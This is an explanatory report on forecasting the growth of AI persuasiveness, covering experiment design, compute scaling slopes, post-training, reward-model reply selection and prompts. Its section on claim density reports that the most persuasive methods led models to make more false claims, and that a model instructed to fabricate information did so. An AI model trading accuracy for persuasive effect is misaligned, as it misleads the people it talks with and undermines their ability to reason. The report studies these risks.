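# How Quickly AI Persuasion Could Advance: Forecasts over Months and Years

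## What persuasion experiments measure and what a forecast must predict

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what people think or do, usually through written text. These systems are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and can converse on almost any subject. Researchers study their persuasive power mostly through online experiments, in which paid volunteers rate their agreement with a policy before and after discussing a political question with a model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to compare models with crowd workers, professional fundraisers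 and champion debaters.

Persuasion experiments measure how persuasive models are at the time of the test. Governments and AI developers also want to know how persuasive models will be next spring or in 2029, who will have them, and whether they will influence people outside paid surveys. The answers depend on what the experiments measure and what quantity the forecast predicts.

### The experiment, step by step

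A participant reads a statement, such as that towns should have a speed limit of 20 miles an hour, and rates their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked three questions on each issue and averaged the answers, which reduces the effect of careless responses. Software randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups. People in the treatment group talk with a model instructed to argue for the statement. People in the control group either have no conversation or chat with a model about something neutral. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one point on the 0–100 scale.

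Apart from chance differences, random assignment makes the two groups alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a gap between them at the end comes from the conversation. People also often answer a question slightly differently the second time they see it, and without a control group this drift would be mistaken for persuasion.

Suppose that 1,000 people talk with a persuasive model and another 1,000 chat with a model about gardening. Both groups start at an average of 48. The treatment group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, so the persuasive effect is 60 − 50 = 10 pp. Comparing the treatment group's averages before and after would overstate the effect as 12 pp.

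That estimate has sampling error, because another 2,000 people would have produced a slightly different number. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 25 points in each group, the standard error of the effect is √(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000), or about 1.1 pp. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 7.8 to 12.2 pp. With only 250 people in each group, it would run from 5.6 to 14.4 pp. Researchers can narrow the interval by using the first rating, since people who start high tend to end high, and removing the part of the final rating that it predicts. If that reduces the standard deviation from 25 points to 15, the interval for the full sample runs from 8.7 to 11.3 pp.

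The interval covers only sampling error. Volunteers on a survey website may differ from the public, and some of them leave early. If people who dislike being lectured quit before the second rating, the experiment will overstate how easy participants are to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, between 3.5 and 5.0 per cent of participants left before that rating, and Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated their main comparisons under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people.

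For one person, a shift of 10 pp might be a move from 45 to 55, from slightly against to slightly in favour. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares it to someone who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring wine. For a group, an average shift of 10 points may mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest stayed put. It doesn't mean that a tenth of the group changed sides. That number has to be counted separately because it depends on where people start: everyone crosses the midpoint if they all move from 45 to 55, but nobody does if they all move from 30 to 40. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of initial opponents supported the statement after talking with a model, but that share would include anyone who would have changed sides anyway.

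A change in percentage points also differs from a relative change. If the effect rises from 10 to 12 percentage points, it has grown by 2 percentage points, or by 20 per cent in relative terms, and headlines tend to use the larger number.

### What the effect does not distinguish

The choice of control group affects the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), gave its control group information cards that favoured one side. It therefore measured what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and the effect would probably be larger if the control group had instead chatted about an unrelated topic, such as gardening. A trend line drawn through both kinds of result would partly reflect the change of method.

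Many earlier studies also used a different format, showing people a single piece of text instead of a conversation. In a direct comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation had an effect 41 to 52 per cent larger than a 200-word message from the same model. A forecaster who combines old studies of single messages with new studies of conversations will find a rising trend even if the models have not become more persuasive.

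The 0–100 scale can't show whether someone was manipulated, since an honest statistic and an invented one can both move a rating by five points. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour, and manipulation as a harmful form of it that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a known bias. Simon uses the word persuasion only for giving reasons that the listener can inspect and reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. To study manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often a model used manipulative techniques, and found that this frequency did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs or choices moved. A forecast that persuasive effects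 will grow therefore does not imply that manipulation will grow too.

Effects on opinions also differ from effects on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants after the conversation to sign a real petition with their name and email address, and offered them the chance to donate money. The conversations affected both outcomes. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the ones that shifted opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A 10 pp effect on signing means ten more signatures for every hundred people, which is not comparable to a 10-point shift on an opinion scale. Most of the available measurements concern opinion, and trends in those effects may be a poor guide to trends in behaviour.

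### What can change in a model, and how fast

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can progress at a different speed. The first stage, pre-training, adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine its output, using billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

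Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and persuasion studies count those used in pre-training. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The smallest model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 had 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ according to outside estimates, nearly five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. To increase training compute tenfold, a developer must first secure the chips, buildings and electricity, so training compute tends to grow over years.

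Post-training shapes how the pre-trained model behaves. Developers may train it further on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), or they may score replies it produces and adjust it towards the high-scoring ones (reinforcement learning). The scores can come from a second model, called a reward model, which in persuasion research predicts how far each candidate reply would move the listener. Post-training is cheap compared with the original training and can be done often. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1 per cent of the original training cost. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in the spring of 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training.

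A prompt is the written instruction a model receives when someone uses it. The simplest prompt in the 2025 experiments told models only to be as persuasive as possible, while others asked for stories, or for facts and evidence. Anyone with access to a model can change its prompt in minutes, at almost no cost, without changing its parameters.

These levers are hard to compare directly, so Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring each by its compute-equivalent gain, the amount of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. For most of the techniques they reviewed, that was more than a fivefold increase. The figure does not carry over to persuasion, because their 2023 review concerned general test scores. The idea still applies, because even in a month when nobody trains a larger model, an existing one can improve by as much as a far larger training run would have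 achieved.

### Four things a forecast could be about

"AI will soon be much more persuasive" could mean that its persuasive effects will be much larger, that models will soon pass a human standard, that the ability will spread to cheap models, or that AI will influence society more.

A forecast of the size of the effect has to specify a fixed experiment. For example, a forecaster might predict the effect that the best available model and prompt will have by a given date in a ten-minute text conversation with British adults about policy, compared with a control group that chats about something neutral. Otherwise, two forecasters can agree on every fact but give different numbers because they have different experiments in mind.

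The date when models become more persuasive than humans depends on the same curve and on which humans they are compared with. In the 2026 experiments, the average effects of the human groups ranged from 4.7 pp for ordinary crowd workers to 9.7 pp for champion debaters with extra coaching. A model that improved by 1 pp a year would need five years to get from the lower figure to the higher one. A forecast of when models will be "better than humans" therefore has to specify the group, and it doesn't predict how persuasive models will become after they pass that group.

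Forecasts about spread estimate how long a cheap model will take to reach a level that leading models have already reached. The delay can be short because copying a capability is easier than developing it first. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites cases where as few as 1,000 examples were enough. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag in persuasion may differ and would need to be measured separately.

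Influence on society depends on how many people have such conversations, how long the effect lasts, what competing messages they hear, and whether a changed opinion leads to a vote or a purchase. Most of these factors depend on people and media, so better models won't necessarily change them. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the dates can be. Suppose that a leading model has an effect of 8 pp in year 0 and gains 1 pp a year, and that the best professional campaigners achieve 10 pp. The model matches them in year 2. A free model that runs on a laptop might reach the original 8 pp as early as year 1. In year 2 a referendum campaign deploys the leading model, and one voter in fifty agrees to a conversation. The average shift across the whole electorate is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 pp, before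 any of the effect fades. With the same effect per conversation, a shift of 2 pp would require one voter in five to take part, which could take another five or ten years if people are slow to take up political conversations with chatbots. The shift across the electorate can also come first, since a model with an effect of only 3 pp that reaches half the electorate moves the average by 1.5 pp, even if it never matches a good campaigner.

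### Forecasts in months and forecasts in years

Most of the pre-trained models that will matter over the next few months already exist or are in training. Post-training and prompting can still change, so the useful evidence is direct comparisons of successive versions of the same model, trials of new methods on existing models, and the record of how often developers release updates. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes two versions of one model, released seven months apart and equal in scale, whose persuasive effects differed by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. A smooth trend fitted to several years of data would not have predicted such a jump.

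A forecast over several years has to combine more uncertain inputs. It must estimate how persuasive effect changes with training compute, how fast compute will grow, how much post-training methods not yet invented might add, and whether people have a limit beyond which argument stops working. Individual jumps matter less over this period because several may partly average out, but errors in the trend matter more. An error of half a percentage point a year grows to about 0.1 pp after three months and 2.5 pp after five years.

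Short forecasts have their own practical difficulty because good measurement is slow. Comparing two models with 1,000 people each, using the narrower spread of 15 points from the example above, gives a 95% interval of 1.3 pp either side of the difference, which is too wide to reliably detect a year's progress at 1 pp a year. Narrowing it to 0.5 pp either side would take about 7,000 people per model. The conversations in the 2026 experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and the researchers had to go back to participants months later to learn how much of the effect lasted. A developer that wants a forecast for the next quarter will have to rely on smaller, quicker tests of the models it already has and accept wide intervals.

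## How persuasion grows with computing power

The best evidence on how the persuasive effect changes with training compute is the 19-model study that Hackenburg and colleagues released as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December. Its main result implies that the effect grows by about 1.1 pp a year at the current growth rate of training compute. But the study's estimate for the model versions that developers release to the public is much lower and could be zero.

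### How the study measured the effect of compute

The study's three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 76,977 responses came from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. The first experiment (29,560 responses) provides most of the comparison between small and large models. The second (27,605) tested training methods aimed at persuasion, and the third (19,812) tested only closed models, including the newest ones. The three experiments covered 707 political statements, but the size comparison in the first used only ten, which the researchers took from YouGov opinion polls. They chose statements with moderate public support so that ratings could rise or fall.

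Each conversation lasted two to ten turns. Participants could leave after two and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Software randomly chose which model each person talked to and which of eight prompts the model received. Each model's result is therefore an average over the same mix of prompts, so a large model can't appear more persuasive merely because it received a better prompt.

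Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models by compute, none of which had extra training in persuasion. Ten were open-weight Qwen and Llama models, made by Alibaba and Meta, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers gave all ten the same post-training, on 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation, so that they differed mainly in their pre-training. The other seven, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.5, two releases of GPT-4o, and Grok-3, were post-trained by their developers, whose methods differ and are mostly secret.

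The analysis takes each model's persuasive effect and fits a line through the results:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here C is training compute in units of 10²¹ operations. The logarithm is base 10, so each tenfold increase in compute adds b percentage points. A separate adjustment for each experiment prevents differences in issues or participants from being mistaken for differences between models.

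Among the ten uniformly trained models, a is 0.43 and b is 1.83. For the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, C is 7.2, so the line predicts an effect of 0.43 + 1.83 × 0.86 = 2.0 pp; the measured effect was 1.2 pp. For the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, C is 36,450, so the line predicts 0.43 + 1.83 × 4.56 = 8.8 pp; the measured effect was 8.7 pp.

Across all 17 models, persuasive effect rises by 1.59 percentage points (pp) per tenfold increase in training compute, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. At that rate, a developer must multiply training compute by about 4.3 to gain each further percentage point. The researchers preregistered this pooled analysis but not the separate fits, which give 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25) for the uniformly trained models and 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) for developers' own versions.

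The uniformly trained models give the clearest estimate of how compute alone affects persuasion. Two of them, the Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, appeared in both the first and second experiments, so their results provide a rough check on that estimate. Their training compute differs by 1.7 orders of magnitude. In the first experiment, their effects were 5.2 and 8.7 pp, a slope of 2.0 pp per tenfold increase in compute. In the second, they were 5.9 and 8.1 pp, a slope of 1.3 pp. The two slopes agree within sampling error, although the slope was about a third lower in the second experiment, where the models argued about nearly 700 issues instead of ten.

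### Why the slope at the frontier is so uncertain

Developers' own versions of models differ in both compute and post-training, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. The study tested the same pre-trained model, Qwen1.5-72B, with two kinds of post-training. Its persuasive effect was 6.3 pp with the researchers' uniform post-training and 8.7 pp with Alibaba's own. Training compute was identical, but the 2.4 pp gap is as large as the pooled slope would predict from a 33-fold increase in compute. Gaps of this size can easily hide a relationship between compute and persuasion or make one appear where there is none.

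In the third experiment, the trend can rise or fall with training compute depending on which two models are compared. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 pp and the March 2025 release 11.8 pp, with the same estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4.5, at about 2.1 × 10²⁶, reached 10.5 pp, and Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶, reached 9.1 pp. The effect therefore rises by 2.6 pp per tenfold increase in compute between the August GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but falls by 2.5 pp per tenfold increase between the March GPT-4o and Grok-3.

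Differences in post-training can bias the fitted slope in either direction. If companies save their best post-training for their largest models, the slope will overstate the effect of compute. In this sample, a late update made one of the smaller closed models the most persuasive of all, which lowers the slope.

This group also has fewer models, and they span about 2.6 orders of magnitude of compute, compared with 3.7 for the uniformly trained ones. Their compute figures are partly guesswork. The figure for GPT-4.5, for example, is based on remarks by industry insiders that it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. These limitations help explain why the interval for the slope includes both zero and 1.83. In a direct comparison, the slope for developers' own versions was 1.39 pp lower than the slope for the uniformly trained models, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72. The relationship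 is therefore probably flatter in this group, although the interval for the difference only just excludes zero.

Models post-trained by OpenAI, Google or xAI matter most for a forecast, because the public uses them and the next frontier model will have this kind of post-training too. The uniformly trained models used at most 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok-3. Applying their slope to a 2028 model assumes that the trend continues far beyond the measured range.

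In newer evidence from human participants, persuasiveness still does not rise consistently with training compute. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four developers' models on immigration and the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about level, and Grok 4 was the weakest. Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends in AI, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a forecast based on training compute alone would have wrongly picked it as the most persuasive. Four models are too few to show how persuasiveness changes with compute, and differences in post-training confound this comparison too.

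*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) did compare sizes within model families, but with AI models as the audience. Larger Gemma, Llama and Qwen models were more influential overall, but most of that advantage came from systems in which all the models were alike. It disappeared in mixed systems, where the smaller Gemma and Llama models did as well as the larger ones or better. The result is weak evidence about human voters, but it is a reason to doubt that the rate at which persuasion grows with model size, measured with one kind of audience, will hold for another.

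### The earlier result for single messages

A year before the conversation study, much of the same team had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reported "sharply diminishing returns" to model size. The team had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024. Participants in the treatment group read one message of roughly 150 to 250 words and then gave their opinion.

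A model of average size in that sample (37.9 billion parameters) had an effect of 5.8 pp. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about a 2.7-fold increase in parameters, added 1.26 pp (interval 0.65 to 1.87). A tenfold increase therefore corresponds to 1.26 × 2.303 = 2.9 pp.

The slope of 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters looks steeper than the 1.59 pp in the conversation study, but the conversation slope is per tenfold increase in compute. Compute is the number of operations used in training, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same text, compute rises tenfold and the slope is still 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in compute. If the text also grows tenfold, compute rises a hundredfold and the slope is 1.45 pp, close to that in the conversation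 study.

The two studies therefore found relationships with the same shape. Both are straight lines on a logarithmic scale but flatten on an ordinary one, because each extra percentage point requires a larger absolute increase than the one before, so either result can be described as "diminishing returns" or as "reliable gains from scale."

The findings differ for the largest models. For single messages, models with 7 to 13 billion parameters persuaded about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models in the sample. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage of size to task completion, which they defined as whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. They scored this from 0 to 3 and found that models scoring 2 or less did not persuade at all. After they adjusted for task completion, the association between size and persuasiveness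 shrank towards zero. The leading models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected persuasiveness to reach a ceiling soon. They had not planned the task completion analysis in advance, and they had not trained any model specifically to persuade.

Small models fell further behind in conversation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama trailed GPT-4o by 3.2 percentage points in the first experiment of the later study. One plausible reason is that a model in conversation has to answer objections and supply relevant material at every turn, as well as write coherently. In the same study, persuasive effects rose with claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. A model that already writes without mistakes can hardly become more coherent, but it may still be able to make more claims.

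Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that scale could increase persuasion more in conversations than in single messages. The direct evidence is thin. Conversations were more persuasive than written messages by 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5, which used about 5.5 times the compute. The 0.7-point difference has a standard error of about 0.9, and the two figures come from experiments that covered different issues.

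The message study also found that the slope varied across its ten issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around the average of 1.26. Messages about affirmative action had small effects that soon levelled off, while messages about healthcare for veterans had larger effects that kept rising for longer. A forecast for a particular referendum would therefore need a wider range than one for the average issue.

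### From compute to calendar time

Turning the slope into calendar time requires a growth rate for training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a rate of five times a year for frontier language models, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The conversion then takes three steps:

1. A fivefold increase is log₁₀(5) = 0.70 orders of magnitude.
2. Each order of magnitude adds 1.59 pp, so a year adds 0.70 × 1.59 = 1.1 pp.
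3. The same calculation with the ends of the slope's interval gives a range from 0.75 to 1.5 pp.

Over six months, computing power grows by 0.35 orders of magnitude, half the one-year increase, which adds about 0.6 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for each group of models, with 95% intervals for the slope in brackets.

| Models used for the slope | Gain per tenfold compute (pp) | Gain in a year (pp) | Gain in six months (pp) |
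|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 [1.07, 2.13] | 1.11 [0.75, 1.49] | 0.56 [0.37, 0.74] |
| Uniformly trained | 1.83 [1.42, 2.25] | 1.28 [0.99, 1.57] | 0.64 [0.50, 0.79] |
| Developers' own versions | 0.32 [−1.18, 1.85] | 0.22 [−0.82, 1.29] | 0.11 [−0.41, 0.65] |

The choice of row affects the forecast more than anything else in the calculation. With the pooled slope, three years of growth would add about 3.3 pp. With the slope for developers' own versions, the central figure is 0.7 pp, with an interval from −2.5 to +3.9 pp. A careful forecaster would probably keep the pooled figure as the central estimate, since there is no obvious reason for compute to stop helping once a company does its own post-training, but would widen the range downwards.

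Uncertainty about compute growth has a smaller effect on the forecast. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that growth is four to six times a year. Across that range, the central estimate varies only from 0.96 to 1.24 percentage points.

If compute grows fivefold each year, it grows tenfold in 17 months and a hundredfold in a little under three years. Hackenburg and colleagues used 10.6 percentage points as the effect of a frontier model in 2025. Based on their pooled slope, a model with ten times the compute would have an effect of 12.2 percentage points (15 per cent larger), and one with a hundred times the compute would have an effect of 13.8 percentage points (30 per cent larger).

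### What the conversion assumes

The first assumption is that the trend line stays straight. A flexible curve fit the uniformly trained models slightly better than a line, but not reliably so, and Hackenburg and colleagues kept the straight line.

The calculation also depends on compute continuing to grow at its recent pace of about fivefold a year. One reason to expect a slowdown is that part of the growth since 2020 came from longer training runs. Their length has grown by about 1.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI, which argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, and the pooled gain would fall from 1.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

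The supply of chips, however, is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Leading companies can outpace this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more closely on total production. If training compute then grew at that 2.5-fold rate, the pooled slope would give 0.6 pp a year instead of 1.1.

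Compute may also grow unevenly from one model to the next. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is only slightly above the one for Grok-3, so based on the pooled slope, the step between them should have added almost nothing to persuasion. Companies rarely disclose their compute, and there may be larger training runs that outsiders don't know about. A six-month forecast is better based on which models are about to appear than on half of an annual average.

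The calculation assumes that all growth in training compute goes to pre-training, because the persuasion study counted pre-training compute. If companies devote a rising share of their compute to post-training, pre-training will grow more slowly than the total. But counting operations misses improvements in algorithms and data that let newer models get more out of the same compute. The slope comes from comparing models of different sizes within about five months, not from tracking one company's models over several years, which would include such improvements.

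Finally, the conversion assumes that the audience stays the same. All the participants talked to these models in late 2024 or the first half of 2025. When Hackenburg and colleagues weighted their sample to match the UK census on age, sex and education, the scaling results hardly changed, which suggests that the sample's makeup on those traits mattered little. But weighting can't show how people will react after several more years of talking to chatbots. They may become warier of fluent arguments or come to trust a system they use every day. Either change could easily have a larger effect than a gain of 1 pp a year.

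## How training methods and prompts can raise persuasion within months

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study found that the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. As far as outsiders can tell, the model hadn't become any larger, and post-training is the likely cause.

The slope of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute shows how large a step this was:

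1. 3.50 ÷ 1.59 = 2.20 orders of magnitude of compute.
2. 10^2.20 is about 160, so a developer relying on scale alone would need roughly 160 times the compute.
3. Compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, and 2.20 ÷ 0.70 is about three years.

OpenAI achieved this in 233 days. The equivalence is rough, because the slope's interval allows for anything from 44 to about 1,900 times the compute. That corresponds to 2.4 to 4.7 years of growth, which is far longer than OpenAI took even at the low end.

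A gain of 3.50 pp in 233 days equals 5.5 pp a year, five times the pace that growth in compute implies, but two versions are too few to tell steady progress from chance. They were the only two versions of one model in the study, and they attracted attention because the gap was so large. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in that period, and the study did not test the versions in between. Suppose that each update raised or lowered the persuasive effect by 2 pp with equal probability. After three updates, the typical net change would be 2 × √3, or about 3.5 pp, even though the long-run trend was zero. The next update could also undo the gain.

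### Choosing the most persuasive reply

OpenAI has not disclosed what made the later GPT-4o more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues also tested methods of their own. For the most successful one, they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with participants to make a reward model. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, the reward model scored how persuasive each was likely to be, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This method did not change the persuading model's parameters.

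The gain from this method depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose their true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 pp. The best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect reward model would add 1.6 pp. With 20 candidates, it would add 1.9 pp. If the candidates are more alike and the standard deviation is 0.3 pp, the best of 12 would add only 0.5 pp.

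On two open Llama models, the reward model raised the persuasive effect by an average of 2.32 pp. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, had its effect rise from about 6 to about 9 pp. On models that developers had already post-trained, the average gain was only 0.63 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. They also regard their results as a lower bound, because all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same prompt. A system that could also switch between strategies might do better.

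Supervised fine-tuning had a much smaller effect on persuasion. The researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, and the gain was 0.26 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

A later study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite ranking. In it, 835 US adults read short texts on ten political issues. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinions by 0.30 standard deviations. Adding preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of arguments to favour the more persuasive one, contributed only another 0.03. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for that second gain runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so a modest benefit remains possible.

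However, Dalmiere and colleagues had first trained their comparison model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing persuasive tasks, so some of the later gain may have come from repairing damage from that training. In their experiment, GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the larger studies. They did not preregister the analysis, and participants read texts instead of having conversations. The result is a reason not to dismiss fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence than the null result from the Llama conversations.

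### Prompts and personal information

A better prompt raised persuasion almost as much as the reward model did, and it required no training. In the 2025 study, models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.34 pp. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence reached 10.60 pp, a relative increase of 27 per cent. The next-best prompt beat the basic instruction by 1.37 pp. Human campaigners use moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, but both did worse than the basic instruction.

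Personalization made the AI only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried adding the participant's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, fine-tuning on conversations that included personal details, and giving those details to the reward model. The average gain in persuasion was 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

The table converts these gains into the growth in training compute that would add as much at the pooled slope.

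| Method | Gain (pp) | Equivalent increase in compute | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160-fold | 3.1 years |
| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.32 | 29-fold | 2.1 years |
| Information prompt | 2.29 | 28-fold | 2.1 years |
| Reward model, developers' models | 0.63 | 2.5-fold | 7 months |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 1.9-fold | 5 months |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.26 (not reliable) | – | – |

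The rows don't add up to a total, because the methods overlap and the researchers measured them on different models.

The information prompt's advantage has not carried over to some newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* used the same prompt in two US experiments in August and November 2025 and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. With the information prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who supported its side by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 17.4 for the plain instruction. GPT-5 raised it by only 11.0 points with the information prompt, compared with 20.4 for the plain instruction. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the information prompt will add 2.29 points to each new model's effect. Each model has to be tested with several prompts, because a test that uses only last year's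 best prompt may understate how persuasive the model can be.

### Claim density and the loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that most of these gains arose because the more persuasive methods led models to make more fact-checkable claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 pp of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the others. Claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between all the study's conditions, and for 75 per cent among developers' own models.

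The relationship was even closer in the 2026 experiments, where the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of humans and models. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why claims matter. Each claim may add a little to the effect, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener cares about, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

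Claim density doesn't fully explain persuasion. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation on the Llama models. At 0.30 pp each, those claims would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain, so the reward model was probably also selecting for something else. In the 2025 US experiments, an AI model's ratings of 4,790 conversations showed no association between persuasion and the use of named sources and numbers. Suggestions of concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with persuasion, perhaps because models suggest action once a listener already agrees. A rating for sources and numbers is not a count of claims, but these results still weaken the case for claim density as a general law.

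If claim density is the main driver, its returns are already diminishing. When the 2026 researchers slowed AI to human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was 4.2 pp less persuasive. At 0.30 pp per claim, the difference should have been 7.5 pp. On a logarithmic scale, the observed difference is about 2.6 pp for each doubling of claims. Doubling again to 74 claims would be hard to do in the same conversation. The unrestricted models already wrote about 1,900 words in about 14 minutes, and twice as many would take around 16 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, not counting the time participants need to type.

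The same methods tended to make models less accurate. In the 2025 study, an AI model with web search rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the later version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate with the information prompt and 78 per cent with other prompts. Its overall share of accurate claims was 12.5 pp lower than the earlier version's. On the Llama models, the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 pp. Fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 pp but had not made those models reliably more persuasive.

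False claims seem to be a by-product of these methods rather than the reason they work. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. In principle, a developer could make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive, but listeners give developers little incentive to do so. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

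### A one-off gain or a continuing trend

To estimate what all these methods could achieve together, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations in the 2025 study with the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation. The measured effect of these conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with an average of 9.4 pp across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.5 pp. The 500 conversations contained 22 claims on average, 30 per cent of them false. The estimate shows what was already possible by May 2025 using only the methods in the study.

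A campaign can move quickly from typical use to the best combination of training methods and prompts, but it can make that gain only once. For persuasion to keep rising this way, developers would have to keep finding methods that add to the earlier ones.

Data from the first year alone can't show whether the gain from a new method is a one-off or will be repeated every year. Suppose that a new method adds 3.5 pp in the first year while compute adds 1.1 pp, for a total of 4.6 pp. If the method was a one-off and compute keeps adding 1.1 pp a year, the total after three years is 3.5 + 3 × 1.1 = 6.8 pp. If developers also find an equally good method every year, the total is 3 × 4.6 = 13.8 pp.

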